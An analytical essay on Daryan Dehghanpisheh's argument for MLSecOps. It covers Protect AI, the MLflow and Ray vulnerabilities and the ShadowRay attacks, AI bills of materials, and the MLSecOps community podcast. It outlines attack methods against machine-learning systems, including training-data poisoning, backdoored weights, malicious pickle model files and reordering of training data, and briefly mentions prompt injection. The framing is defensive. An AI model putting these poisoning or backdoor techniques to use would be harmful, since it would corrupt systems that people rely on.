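# Daryan Dehghanpisheh's Case for MLSecOps and the MLSecOps Community

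## What Dehghanpisheh argued and what MLSecOps means

MLSecOps, short for machine learning security operations, is the practice of building security into every stage of a machine-learning system's life, from its training data to the running service that returns its answers. The term is modeled on DevSecOps, which means roughly the same thing for ordinary software. Daryan "D" Dehghanpisheh, a co-founder of the security company Protect AI, has promoted the practice since 2022. He argued that companies were putting models to serious use while still relying on security tools and habits meant for ordinary software.

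Dehghanpisheh came to security from the business side of technology. His conference biography on Sched lists more than twelve years at Intel, then posts at the New York Stock Exchange and the property developer Howard Hughes. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, he led the AI and machine-learning solution architects, the engineers who help customers use its tools. He then founded Protect AI with Ian Swanson, another AWS executive. Salesforce Ventures' *Welcome, Protect AI!* (2023) also lists Badar Ahmed as a founder. The company launched in December 2022 with $13.5 million from investors and a free first product, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Protect AI launches with $13.5 million in funding* (2022). Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security firm, has since bought it, and Dehghanpisheh now heads the AI security go-to-market team there, according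 to his 4YFN speaker page, *Daryan Dehghanpisheh*. He and Swanson both had products to sell throughout this period.

### DevOps, DevSecOps and MLOps

Software companies used to separate the developers who wrote programs from the operators who ran them. Developers wanted to release changes often, while operators wanted to keep the programs from breaking. DevOps, which *SecMLOps* (2026) traces to Patrick Debois at the Agile Conference in 2008, brought the two groups together and automated releases. When a developer submits a change, a server builds, tests and releases the program, sometimes many times a day.

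A security review at the end of a yearly release cycle could not keep up with that pace. DevSecOps therefore put automated security checks inside the same path, so that a build fails if, for example, the program includes a library with a known flaw. Practitioners call this "shifting left" because the checks move earlier on a left-to-right timeline.

MLOps applies the DevOps approach to machine learning models. Swanson described the cycle in *The Five Pillars Of MLSecOps With Ian Swanson*, an interview on the podcast The Secure Developer. A team explores and cleans its data, splits it into training and test sets, trains and tunes a model, saves it to a file, puts it on a server and monitors its performance, then starts again. The repetition matters because a model can get worse even if no one changes it. Ordinary software keeps working as long as its requirements hold, but a model's accuracy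 depends on the world still resembling its training data.

### A fraud model, stage by stage

*What Is MLSecOps?*, a glossary entry from the security-training company CyberDefenders, opens with an invented example of a bank's fraud-detection model that retrains every night on the transactions it scored that day. We can follow this example through the whole pipeline to see where ordinary security checks work and where they fail.

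The first asset is the training data, which here is the bank's store of past transactions, each labeled fraudulent or legitimate. An attacker can poison it by regularly making a few purchases that resemble the fraud planned for later but that the bank records as legitimate. The model is retrained on these purchases each night, and after a few cycles it stops flagging the real fraud. Access controls would stop an outsider from editing the records directly, but they don't prevent this attack, which requires no break-in to a server and no flaw in the code. One remedy is to filter the training data, as the consultancy NTT DATA's *Are you ready for MLSecOps?* (2020) recommended. But it is hard for a filter to distinguish an attack from an honest change in how people spend. NTT DATA noted that many models lost accuracy during the COVID-19 pandemic simply because their input data had shifted.

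At the training stage, the assets are the code and the outside libraries it imports. Data scientists usually begin in a Jupyter notebook, a web-based document where they write and run code piece by piece. An attacker who compromises a library can run code on the training machine as soon as someone imports it. Alejandro Saucedo, an engineering director at the machine-learning company Seldon, gave a real example in VentureBeat's *Adopting MLSecOps for secure machine learning at scale*. Compromised copies of Ctx, a long-established Python package, were downloaded about 27,000 times before they were found to contain code that stole information.

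Ordinary scanners compare a project's libraries with the public list of known vulnerabilities (the CVE list) and flag outdated versions. They miss libraries that have only recently become malicious, which is equally true for ordinary software. Notebooks added another problem because existing code analysers could not read them, according to SiliconANGLE's account of the Protect AI launch. Swanson also pointed out that data scientists often install packages in a notebook with access to live, sensitive data before they commit any code, so a check that runs at commit comes too late.

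Training produces a model file containing the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Many teams save that file in Python's "pickle" format, which can carry instructions that run when someone loads the file. An attacker who gets the bank to load a doctored file can therefore run code on the bank's machines. A checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, would reveal a swap made after training, provided that someone recorded the fingerprint and checks it. But *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023), from Robust Intelligence, a company whose business was testing models, stated that traditional security tools did not inspect model files for unsafe contents. A back door in the weights is harder to deal with, because nobody can spot it by reading them, and an engineer who learns that it exists has no faulty line of code to correct.

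Once the model is live, the asset to protect is the service that answers requests. A fraudster can submit trial payments until one gets through, or query the model many thousands of times to build a copy. Ordinary web security works well against the cruder attacks because logins and request limits slow the attacker down. Swanson recommended such limits against copying. These measures do not stop a single well-formed fraudulent payment that the model wrongly classifies as legitimate. Robust Intelligence described a similar attack on a live face-recognition check in China, which two people fooled in 2018 to collect $77 million through fraudulent tax invoices.

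### The argument of the 2022 essay

Those uneven checks are the background to Dehghanpisheh's essay *AI Zero Days: Why we need MLSecOps, now*, on Protect AI's blog. He began by recounting how, in the company's first days, some of its most advanced partners described their security problems. All of them had trouble overseeing their machine-learning pipelines, some raised regulation, and two mentioned deliberate manipulation of a model. The founders then looked for weaknesses in the machine-learning supply chain, meaning the outside data, models, code libraries and tools a system depends on. They called what they found "AI Zero Days".

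Dehghanpisheh used the term "zero day" loosely. In security, it means a flaw for which no patch yet exists, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. He explained this usual meaning correctly, but then applied the term to supply-chain vulnerabilities in machine learning generally, without requiring that they be unpatched.

Dehghanpisheh's argument starts with the claim that even the most advanced machine-learning companies keep no detailed list of every asset in their machine-learning code. He compared this to Log4j, a logging library in which researchers found a severe flaw in 2021. Companies then had to find every place where they used it, and a company with no list of its machine-learning components could not do the same if one of them had a flaw. He wrote that the lack of such lists became "readily apparent" while Protect AI was designing its first products, but he did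 not name any of the companies or say how many there were.

A company without a list might still find its weak points by scanning for them, but Dehghanpisheh reported that existing scanners had blind spots because their makers had not adapted them to machine-learning assets. He openly based this on unnamed customers, "hundreds" of them over the course of Protect AI's founding. The company's first product came out in December 2022 and was free, so many of these customers were presumably people the founders hoped to sell to. Their reports may still be true, but nobody outside Protect AI can check who they were or what they were asked.

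The claim about people rests on the same kind of evidence. Dehghanpisheh wrote that application developers now treat security as part of their job, but that "many" customers had told him their data scientists and machine-learning engineers did not yet put it at the forefront of their work. He gave ChatGPT as a public example, citing the large amount of research into prompts that made it misbehave. The example is weak support because it shows that OpenAI released a product people could manipulate, but not whether the engineers had ignored the risk or had known about it and lacked a fix.

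Finally, he said that nobody had closed the gap because security vendors lacked expertise in machine learning, and the companies that sold machine-learning platforms assumed that security vendors would handle it. He relied on his own judgement for this, citing no customers or documents and giving no example of a supplier declining the job. This may still be the point he was best placed to judge, since AWS sells such a platform and he had led engineers in that business. He concluded by saying that Protect AI intended to fill the gap, starting with notebooks.

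Readers can check some of the essay's claims. Dehghanpisheh cited newly published vulnerabilities in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most widely used frameworks for building models, that could allow attackers to crash a system or overflow its memory. He also described how a compromised package in Jupyter could plant malicious code in every model trained on a machine and leak the data that those models later processed. These examples establish that the supply chain has flaws, but not how many companies lack an inventory or how much their scanners miss. A few months later, Robust Intelligence partly supported his point about scanners but corrected it, saying that existing tools could already check a model's software libraries but missed the model files. Robust Intelligence sold into the same market, so it also had a commercial interest in the claim.

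In Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Swanson later said that security chiefs commonly guess they have 100 to 150 live models when they actually have tens of thousands. In Palo Alto Networks' *Are Enterprises Securing the Wrong Layer of AI?*, he described a financial institution whose guess was off by more than 90,000. The article doesn't name the institution or explain how to count duplicates and abandoned copies, which could make up much of the total. It is plausible that companies undercount their models, but the size of the error is not reliable.

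Dehghanpisheh's four claims could all be true without companies needing new security products. Saucedo, writing a few months before Protect AI's launch, described many of the same problems, including exposed models and compromised libraries, but thought that they "don't need new technology to be addressed". He wanted strict access permissions, regular checks of dependencies, and staff who apply both. He has a good case for a library like Ctx, but his remedy is less convincing for a doctored model file, because diligence helps little when an employee's scanner cannot read the file. Swanson's position was closer to Saucedo's than the sales pitch suggests. He told The Secure Developer that the main gap was visibility, and that existing scanners might do some of the testing once security teams could see into the machine-learning pipeline. On that view, the inventory matters most, which helps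 to explain why Protect AI put such effort into the AI bill of materials, a list of the datasets, models and code in a system.

Protect AI's *Posts by Daryan Dehghanpisheh* dates the essay to 21 October 2022. However, the surviving text mentions the "recent release" of ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not release until 30 November. Dehghanpisheh must have published the essay later than the list indicates, or revised it. A revision around December seems likely, since the long passage on notebooks would suit the company's launch of its notebook scanner that month.

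### How far the DevSecOps parallel goes

Dehghanpisheh compared MLSecOps with DevSecOps most directly in *Can 'MLSecOps' do for MLOps, what DevSecOps is doing for DevOps?*, an interview with the journalist Byron Acohido for the site Last Watchdog. He said that DevSecOps puts security at the heart of DevOps, and that Protect AI wanted to do the same for MLOps and "treat security as an integral part of development, not just as an afterthought". Last Watchdog discloses that it provides consulting services to the vendors it covers, so the interview is better read as a statement of his position than as a test of it.

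The parallel with DevSecOps holds up as a description of an attitude, but the mechanics carry over less well. DevSecOps works because software passes through a few known checkpoints where automated tools can inspect the code. In the fraud example, the poisoned transactions never pass through such a checkpoint, and the risky work in the notebook happens before it reaches one. A developer can also patch a faulty line of code, while a model with a back door may need retraining. Swanson, who explained the practice more often than Dehghanpisheh did, conceded much of this. In an article for Forbes, Swanson wrote that MLSecOps "combines the important aspects of DevSecOps and MLOps", but that it has to cover data, models and machine-learning tools as well as code.

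### The five areas

Swanson divided MLSecOps into five areas, which do not appear in Dehghanpisheh's essay. The closest to the essay is supply chain vulnerability, which covers weaknesses in anything a team takes from outside. Swanson's example was a severe flaw in MLflow, a popular tool for managing models. Model provenance is the record of where a model came from and how it has changed. To show why it matters, Swanson told The Secure Developer about an unnamed healthcare organisation where an insider stole patient data while building models. The organisation reviewed only finished models, so it caught the theft late and could not reconstruct what the insider had done.

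Governance, risk and compliance means knowing which laws apply to a system and being able to show that it complies with them. Swanson said that for ordinary software this mostly involves rules and terms, while regulators of AI also ask what a model is for and whom it affects. Trusted AI covers fairness, bias and explainability, which is the ability to say why a model reached a given decision.

The remaining area is adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that manipulate a model through its data or inputs, and of defences against them. Swanson was surprisingly lukewarm about it, calling it "a little bit more future state" and saying that most of the research assumed an attacker with complete access to the model, which real attackers seldom have. He made an exception for prompt injection, which anyone who can type into a chatbot can attempt by writing text meant to make the language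 model ignore its instructions.

Trusted AI differs from the other areas because security normally supposes an adversary, and a lending model can treat applicants unfairly without one. The podcast's host, Guy Podjarny, asked Swanson whether companies were putting this work under their security teams. Swanson answered that machine-learning teams were responsible for it, working with legal and compliance staff, and that legal teams were getting more involved. Podjarny replied that companies such as TikTok and Meta had eventually merged the two functions, perhaps because both involve thinking about unintended consequences, and Swanson agreed.

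Others who used the term differed on whether MLSecOps includes fairness and explainability. Eugene Neelou, co-founder of the AI security company Adversa AI, listed eighteen controls across six pipeline stages in his version, but did not include either. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, justified the practice by pointing to data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model inversion (recovering private training data from a model), all of which require an attacker. NTT DATA, however, wanted teams to confirm that a model was explainable before release, and Robust Intelligence included fairness in the same independent assessment as security.

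Explainability has a stronger case for inclusion in MLSecOps than fairness does. If the bank can see why its fraud model approved a payment, it has some chance of noticing that the approval depended on a pattern planted by an attacker. Fairness and security use some of the same records, because auditors looking for bias and investigators looking for poisoning both need to know what data went into the model. But the tests and expertise differ, so it makes more sense to treat fairness as a related job that uses the same inventory. The inventory can't explain the model's decisions by itself, since even a complete list of the bank's datasets and libraries would not show a customer why the model declined her card. Swanson therefore overstated its value when he wrote that knowing exactly what is in a model makes it possible to explain the model.

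### Who coined the word

In the January 2026 podcast, Swanson said that Protect AI "helped coin" the term about three and a half to four years earlier, which would be the first half of 2022. Dehghanpisheh does not claim this in the essay. The term appeared in writing before the date Swanson gave.

NTT DATA published its post on 22 May 2020, and the post's author wrote of introducing "MLSecOps" and a simple framework running from data preparation to deployment. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development*, an October 2021 paper on organising teams to attack and defend models, presented "Machine Learning Security Operations or MLSecOps" as a counterpart to DevSecOps. The paper cites a source for the term, which suggests that its authors had met it elsewhere. Saucedo was already writing about "the rise of MLSecOps" in May 2022, the month of the Ctx compromise.

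On a slide in his talk *Introducing MLSecOps*, which Adversa AI's *MLSecOps* (2022) dates to 1 December 2022, Neelou stated that he coined the term in 2017, earlier than any of these dates. The Robust Intelligence post of February 2023 repeats the claim, but its author calls Neelou a colleague and had organised a 2022 competition with him, so it adds little independent support. Neither the slides nor the post cites anything written in 2017. Neelou may well be right, since people often use a word in talks and conversation for years before it reaches print. The term is also such an obvious compound that several people could have coined it separately. Carleton University's *New Publication* announced a paper by the doctoral student Xinrui Zhang that introduced a similar term, "SecMLOps". The paper was presented in December 2022, the month Protect AI launched.

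The earliest known dated use of "MLSecOps" is NTT DATA's. Neelou's claim that the term dates to 2017 is possible but undocumented. Protect AI did not coin the term in 2022, but it has a better claim to having popularized it, partly through MLSecOps.com, the community site it founded.

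## Security flaws in machine-learning tools and the proposed inventory

In his 2022 essay on Protect AI's blog, Dehghanpisheh took his first example from the Jupyter notebook. He wrote that attackers who want to run their own code on an ordinary web application usually have to find a particular way in, while in Jupyter they only need to get a user to import a package. He imagined a malicious package that would tamper with every model trained on the machine. Such a package might replace the function that saves models, so that every saved file carries extra instructions that run when a server loads it.

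This scenario is plausible but hypothetical, and Dehghanpisheh named no company that had suffered it. Attackers do get malicious packages onto machines this way, as in the Ctx theft of 2022. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's electronic-intelligence and cyber security agency, mentions a 2024 case in which users of a compromised AI library unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency. In both cases, though, the attackers seem to have wanted information or free computing power, which are easier to turn into money than a corrupted model.

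### The MLflow flaws

In March 2023, a few months after the essay, Protect AI announced two security flaws in MLflow, an open-source tool that the data company Databricks released in 2018. Data scientists use MLflow to record experiments, store versions of a model and package one for use. *AIØD*, Protect AI's unsigned announcement, reported that MLflow was downloaded more than 13 million times a month and named Intel, Siemens and H&M among its users.

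MLflow records a "source" for every model version, which is the location of that version's files. The server did not check that this location held a model, so an attacker could register an invented model, give a private folder on the server as its source, and read files from that folder. This flaw, CVE-2023-1177, received the maximum severity score of 10. A milder flaw, CVE-2023-1176, let an attacker learn whether a file existed but not read its contents.

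In *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow*, the journalist Lucian Constantin explained that an attacker could use the file that lists user accounts on every Linux server to find the folders where engineers keep their keys for logging in to other machines. Seven in ten of the publicly reachable MLflow servers also stored their models on Amazon's cloud, so they probably held cloud credentials that an attacker could use to get further into a company's systems. MLflow did not require a password for any of this by default.

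Protect AI said that MLflow 2.2.1 fixed CVE-2023-1177 and 2.2.2 fixed CVE-2023-1176. *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*, a running list from the software company GitLab, gives 2.2.1 as the fix for both. Version 2.2.1 came out three weeks before the announcement, and its release notes did not mention a security fix, so users had no particular reason to update quickly.

According to the announcement, more than 800 "publicly accessible entities and corporations" were using MLflow. Constantin described the same figure as a count of installations on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. His description is more cautious, since one company can run several installations. The figure doesn't show how many owners had already updated their servers, and it excludes servers inside company networks, which an intruder might also reach.

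Four days after the announcement, a user of huntr.dev, the site where Protect AI ran a bug-bounty program, bypassed the patch. The patch rejected locations that started at the top of the server's disk, but the user found another way to write the same location. On 20 April another researcher reported a second bypass, which worked only against the separate storage servers where MLflow can keep model files. Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023) stated that version 2.2.3 stopped all of these attacks. However, GitLab's list includes a file-access flaw from 2023 in versions before 2.3.1, so upgrading to 2.2.3 was not enough. By then the number of publicly reachable servers had grown from 867 to more than 1,000.

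Protect AI called the two original flaws "AI Zero Days", but they don't meet the usual definition, which Dehghanpisheh gave in his essay, because fixes were available when the company announced them. The first bypass comes closer, since it worked against updated servers until MLflow's maintainers issued another patch. People running servers only had to upgrade in March 2023, whereas a true zero day would have required them to find some other protection.

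Researchers have continued to find similar flaws. In October 2025, the Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described another failure to check a file path, which let an attacker without a password run code on the server. GitLab's entries for 2026 include a default password written into MLflow's configuration file, and job-running functions that remained open to anyone even when authentication was turned on. Three years after the first announcement, an attacker could again point a model's source field at private files in versions up to 3.9.0, this time by labelling the request as a prompt.

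In 2023 Protect AI showed what an attacker could do to MLflow but did not report any actual attacks. That changed in August 2026 with CVE-2026-64849. MLflow can send automatic notices, called webhooks, to a web address the user supplies, and it has a function for testing them. According to the CVE Program's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, MLflow checked the original address but followed any redirect without checking where it led. An attacker without a password could use this to reach private services behind the server, including the cloud services that hold credentials, and read their replies. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw.

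The CVE Program published the record on 17 August. Two days later CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use and marked the exploitation as "active". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) confirms the listing. Neither document gives the number of victims or shows whether the attacks began before the fix.

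### The ShadowRay attacks

Ray, an open-source framework developed by Anyscale, spreads large computing jobs across a cluster of machines. It is designed to run whatever code its users send, and for years it had no built-in authentication, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on it. In November 2023, security researchers published this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, along with four other flaws.

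Anyscale fixed the other four flaws but did not accept that the fifth, Ray's lack of authentication, was a flaw. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) stated that it was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". The company reasoned that anyone with access to Ray is already entitled to run any code on it, so owners have to protect the network around the cluster. It also worried that a built-in check would give people false confidence, but promised to add authentication as an extra layer.

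Many owners did not protect the network. In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, reported that attackers were using exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) described the clusters as "misconfigured" and offered users a tool to check their own.

*ShadowRay 2.0*, a report for Oligo by Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), describes a later, larger campaign. The attackers submitted jobs to exposed clusters, then used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every machine in each cluster. They shut down rival miners and kept processor use to about 60% to avoid notice. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number of victims must be smaller, because some of these servers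 were honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

Anyscale has since added authentication to Ray without accepting the vulnerability report. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called authentication a "missing layer" in Ray's security. VulnCheck noted in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* that the first version to include it left it off by default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters on a user's own machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. But the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) is still labeled "Disputed", with a note that Anyscale considers the report irrelevant.

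Anyscale's original defence was reasonable for a cluster on a closed network, but its advice to keep Ray off the public internet would not have protected developers from a later flaw, CVE-2025-62593. If a developer running Ray on a private computer visited a malicious website, the site could send commands to Ray through the browser. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) attributed this to the Ray team's "longstanding decision" not to authenticate requests. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 17 August 2026, according to the security company Field Effect.

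### Ordinary faults in unfamiliar tools

These cases show that popular machine-learning tools were poorly secured and that attackers eventually found the flaws. They are weaker evidence that companies need a new discipline. Failing to check a file path or require a password is an old mistake in web software. The official records classify both the 2026 MLflow flaw and the ShadowRay flaw as server-side request forgery, which can affect any kind of web server.

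The remedies are also familiar, and a competent system administrator could apply them without knowing anything about machine learning. Dan McInerney, the Protect AI engineer who found CVE-2023-1177, told Constantin that the safest course was to keep MLflow on an internal network, limit who could reach it and require a password.

Some of the recorded flaws fit Dehghanpisheh's argument better. GitLab's list for 2024 includes eight MLflow flaws in which an uploaded malicious model could run code on the computer of anyone who used it. Loading untrusted data unsafely is also a well-known software fault, but here a security team has to understand that a model file can behave like a program. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends file formats that store only a model's weights and cannot run code, and says they rarely have significant drawbacks. Teams that can adopt these formats avoid much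 of the problem without a new kind of scanner.

Dehghanpisheh's best reply is that security teams could not protect tools they could not see. Protect AI's MLflow announcement supported this with a checkable example. Nmap maps the machines on a network, and Nessus searches them for known flaws. Both scanners identify a program by its "fingerprint", the pattern of its responses, but neither had fingerprints for machine-learning services. A scan could find the server but not identify MLflow or its version.

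The same announcement showed that the repair was small. A team could search Nmap's results for the title of MLflow's web page, and Protect AI had already submitted a fingerprint to Nmap's database. That looks more like a gap in an existing tool than a case for a separate practice, but new machine-learning tools keep appearing, and someone who knows them has to keep filling such gaps. In August 2026, Field Effect was still warning that Ray is hard to find because people install it as a Python package inside AI environments and not as a conventional business application.

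### The AI bill of materials

Dehghanpisheh's remedy for poor visibility was the AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program that companies already use to check for known flaws. He presented the idea in a short talk at the 2024 RSA Conference, an annual gathering of the security industry. Protect AI's *Revolutionizing AI Security with an AI Bill of Materials (AI-BOM)*, the company's summary of the talk, lists what the inventory should cover:

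- the models and data that a system depends on
- the licences attached to them
- the machine-learning tools and pipeline
- the training data and where it came from
- vulnerabilities, both "known and unknown"

No inventory can list an unknown vulnerability. At most it can record the parts of a system in which one might later turn up.

The inventory is most useful when someone announces a flaw. If the bank with the fraud model had kept one in March 2023, its security team could have searched for MLflow and found each server, its version and the person responsible for it. That person could then have upgraded the server or taken it off the internet. An ordinary SBOM could also have supported these steps, since MLflow is a Python package.

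The AI-BOM would have shown which models and datasets each server held, so the team could work out what a thief might have copied and which models to compare with trusted originals. If the announcement had concerned a poisoned public dataset instead, the team could have looked up every model trained on it, which an SBOM would not show. These uses depend on the inventory being complete, and a server that a data scientist set up without telling anyone would be missing from both the inventory and the scan.

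Protect AI's *Securing the AI Future*, a company post on the same idea, claims that the inventory helps at every stage of an attack, from early scouting to the final damage. The claim is most convincing for the stage when an attacker plants malicious code, because defenders can compare what is installed with the inventory. At other stages, the inventory mainly helps defenders decide where to put other defences. Both posts end by promoting Radar, the Protect AI product that generated and updated these inventories.

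### What an inventory would miss

Around the same time, the US Army asked for advice on a similar inventory for Project Linchpin, its effort to build a pipeline for AI in intelligence, cyber and electronic-warfare systems. The Army wanted an SBOM, a description of each model and its intended use, and a history of the training data. The security firm Trail of Bits assessed the plan, and its conclusions also apply to Dehghanpisheh's proposal.

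Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* supported the basic idea because the inventory would capture datasets, training settings and other things that SBOM tools overlook. Its main objection was that a static list cannot capture everything that happens during training, such as the order in which a model receives its data. A model adjusts its weights after each batch of examples, so the order can affect what it learns. An attacker who controlled that order might skew the model using only genuine records, and the inventory would not change. Protect AI advertised real-time updates, but even an up-to-date list of datasets would not reveal this attack.

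Trail of Bits also noted that many companies build on models that other firms run for them, so they cannot see how those firms trained them. It recommended combining the inventory with data cleaning, searches for anomalies, and checks on the machines used for training. It considered tools that could automatically trace a dataset's history "still years away".

A more basic difficulty was the lack of a sound database of weaknesses in models and their data. An SBOM is useful because a team can check each item against the public CVE list. This works for tools such as MLflow and Ray, which have entries on that list. For models, Trail of Bits found that the proposed databases did not even clearly define an AI vulnerability. A bank could have recorded every property of its fraud model and still been unable to look up whether the model was faulty.

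### Government guidance since 2024

Government agencies have since recommended the inventory. The Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on the AI supply chain in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance advises organisations to "require and maintain" an AI bill of materials together with an SBOM, or equivalent documents. Dehghanpisheh had proposed something close to this two years earlier, and the agencies have no such product to sell.

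The agencies were more cautious about how well the tools work. They described purpose-built AI bills of materials as still emerging and methods for tracking every change to a dataset as still in development. They said the effectiveness of the growing range of AI security tools "can be hard to verify" and told organisations to assess the tools for themselves. They also treated AI supply-chain risk as part of an organisation's wider security strategy, where the usual rules for new software still apply. This approach is closer to extending existing security work than to founding a separate practice.

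Several of the March 2026 additions address problems that an inventory cannot solve. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the revision added advice to quarantine and test outside data before use, and to test whether models perform as expected. Repeated tests might catch a model that someone had skewed through the order of its training data, but only if they happened to cover the changed behaviour.

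Work on what an inventory should contain has progressed further. TechInformed reported that the guidance refers readers to a machine-learning format from CycloneDX, a standard for bills of materials. In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group published minimum contents for an AI inventory, divided into seven groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. For weaknesses in the models themselves, the March guidance relies on two reference works, from the US standards institute NIST and the research organisation MITRE, which classify types of attack. These can help a bank decide what to test for, but they don't list defective models that it could check its own against.

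## The MLSecOps community and what practitioners said there

In his 2022 essay, Dehghanpisheh based his claims about data scientists and missing tools on unnamed customers. Practitioners later discussed the same problems under their own names in a community that his company, Protect AI, started. The company opened MLSecOps.com on 30 March 2023, the same month it announced the MLflow flaws. The website had a podcast, learning materials, events and a Slack group.

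Protect AI (2023) used its launch announcement to invite anyone interested in the subject to join, particularly data scientists, engineers, researchers and security professionals. Dehghanpisheh said these groups needed "a gathering place" where they could work together on new ways to secure AI, and that the rapid spread of large language models made this more urgent. He added that the company was "excited to be leading this movement to MLSecOps".

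At the end of the same announcement, Protect AI also used "MLSecOps", the name of a community open to everyone, for a "new market segment" in security that it planned to define and lead. The company therefore had a commercial reason to present the subject as new, though free interviews and training can still help people who never buy anything. Protect AI also employed the community's manager, and the community's site covered the five areas that Swanson had set out.

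Three people endorsed the launch. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, said that adversarial machine learning was advancing quickly and called for a new approach to defences. Swanson considered that area the least pressing, so Tramèr may have welcomed the forum without sharing the company's priorities. Christina Liaghati of MITRE mostly described MITRE's work, including ATLAS, a tool for helping organisations counter attacks on machine learning, and said she looked forward to discussing collaboration. Dan Plastina, a former vice president of AWS Security Services, said that companies needed to modify their existing security practices. His praise was not independent, because he was also an adviser to Protect AI, as the company disclosed.

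Protect AI promised weekly podcasts. Apple lists 58 episodes of the company's *The MLSecOps Podcast* from 2023 to 2025, or roughly one every two weeks.

In September 2024 Protect AI added MLSecOps Foundations, a free video course with a certificate. It was led by Diana Kelley, the company's chief information security officer, who had previously worked at Microsoft, IBM and Symantec. The course had four parts and 20 modules averaging three minutes each, or about an hour in total. According to SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI launches free MLSecOps Foundations course for AI security certification* (2024), it covered risk assessment, supply-chain audits, incident response plans and how to build an "MLSecOps dream team". An hour is enough for an introduction, but the certificate is weak evidence that its holder can secure a machine-learning pipeline.

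### The February 2024 episode

The episode most relevant to Dehghanpisheh's argument is *Securing AI*, which Protect AI released on 29 February 2024. He co-hosted it with Martin Stanley, a CISA branch chief then on assignment to NIST, whom he introduced as a friend and "a bit of a mentor". The guests were Gary Givental of IBM and Kaleb Walton, who had recently left IBM to become a principal security architect at FICO, the company best known for credit scores.

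Givental had hired Walton at a start-up, and they had worked together for nearly 20 years. Their two opinions were not based on independent cases, because much of what they described came from the same work at IBM. There they helped run a service that protects other companies' networks and trains models on data from those networks.

Stanley said CISA considers AI software. AI therefore comes under Secure by Design, the agency's effort to get manufacturers to build in basic protections so that customers don't have to configure them. By that standard, MLflow and Ray both fell short, and Anyscale's advice to protect the surrounding network would not have been enough.

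He also separated the security of systems and data, which was CISA's concern, from how operating those systems benefits or harms people, which he was working on at NIST. He considered both important. This distinction puts fairness outside security, whereas Swanson included it in MLSecOps.

However, Stanley distinguished MLSecOps from cybersecurity. In an earlier interview, excerpted in Protect AI's *The MLSecOps Podcast Season 2 Finale*, he compared it to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, saying that both dealt specifically with the risks of AI, while organisations managed cybersecurity and privacy through other arrangements.

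### Ordinary security first, then the data

Givental's team began by treating machine learning as "just another piece of technology" inside a protected environment. They checked outside libraries for flaws and secured the data centre, the computers and the connections between programs, which Givental called normal DevSecOps tasks. The main addition was training data, which came from customers' networks, so the team had to ask where each piece originated and whether it was safe to use. He compared bringing in this data to poking small holes in a guarded wall.

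IBM avoided part of this problem for its large language models by training them on a curated collection that it called the "blue pile". That didn't help Givental's team, whose models had to learn from customers' own data. He also acknowledged that his team had an easier job than many others because it controlled the environment everything ran in. His estimate of how much ordinary DevSecOps can do may be too optimistic for a company that installs its software on customers' machines, where it has less control.

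Walton similarly advised companies to have traditional DevSecOps and infrastructure security, which he called "the basic blocking and tackling", in place before adding anything for AI. He said they should then trace what data they have, where it enters and leaves, and what goes into each model. He wanted teams to borrow as much as possible from the software development they already knew, because they would otherwise find the subject too complex.

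Omar Khawaja, a security executive at Databricks, made a stronger case for tracking data in another episode that month. He said AI brought many of the same types of risk as ordinary software, under different names. But the raw material of a model is data, rather than code as in an ordinary application. He gave the example of a model that suddenly starts to misbehave, where the team has to know which version of the data it was trained on before they can tell whether the data was deliberately poisoned, was of poor quality, or wasn't the cause. Security teams had often treated records of their data as "nice to have" because patching and authentication came first, but Khawaja thought AI made these records essential.

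Khawaja's example supports Dehghanpisheh's case for an inventory more convincingly than Dehghanpisheh's own exchange with Sandy Dunn, another guest. He asked her how vital an AI bill of materials was, and she called such lists "critical resources" without giving an example of a company that had used one. Khawaja explained what a team could do with the records. He had an interest too, since Databricks was introducing its own AI security framework, but his example doesn't depend on anyone buying a particular product.

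### Data scientists and developers

The guests most clearly supported Dehghanpisheh's claim, made in his essay, that data scientists did not yet put security at the forefront of their work. Walton described the same problem from experience. He said that developers in a mature software team get security checks in their editing tools and whenever they submit code. The researchers who built models had none of these checks and "don't even know what you're talking about", he said, although he added that such controls were becoming more common.

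Part of the difficulty is that a researcher usually needs real data to build a useful model, while a developer can write a program using invented data. Walton's team struggled to provide data that was both safe to share and useful. Givental gave the example of data scientists in North America who needed to use a European customer's records, which raised questions under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. The team might need a "sandbox", a secure environment where the scientists could work with the records but not take them out.

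Givental thought that researchers and developers wanted to do their jobs, and that every new control slowed them down. On his account, the problem is more that employers give data scientists no easy way to work securely than that data scientists neglect security. Stanley added that security professionals could also fail to recognise what they were seeing in a researcher's work. Training only the data scientists would not fix that.

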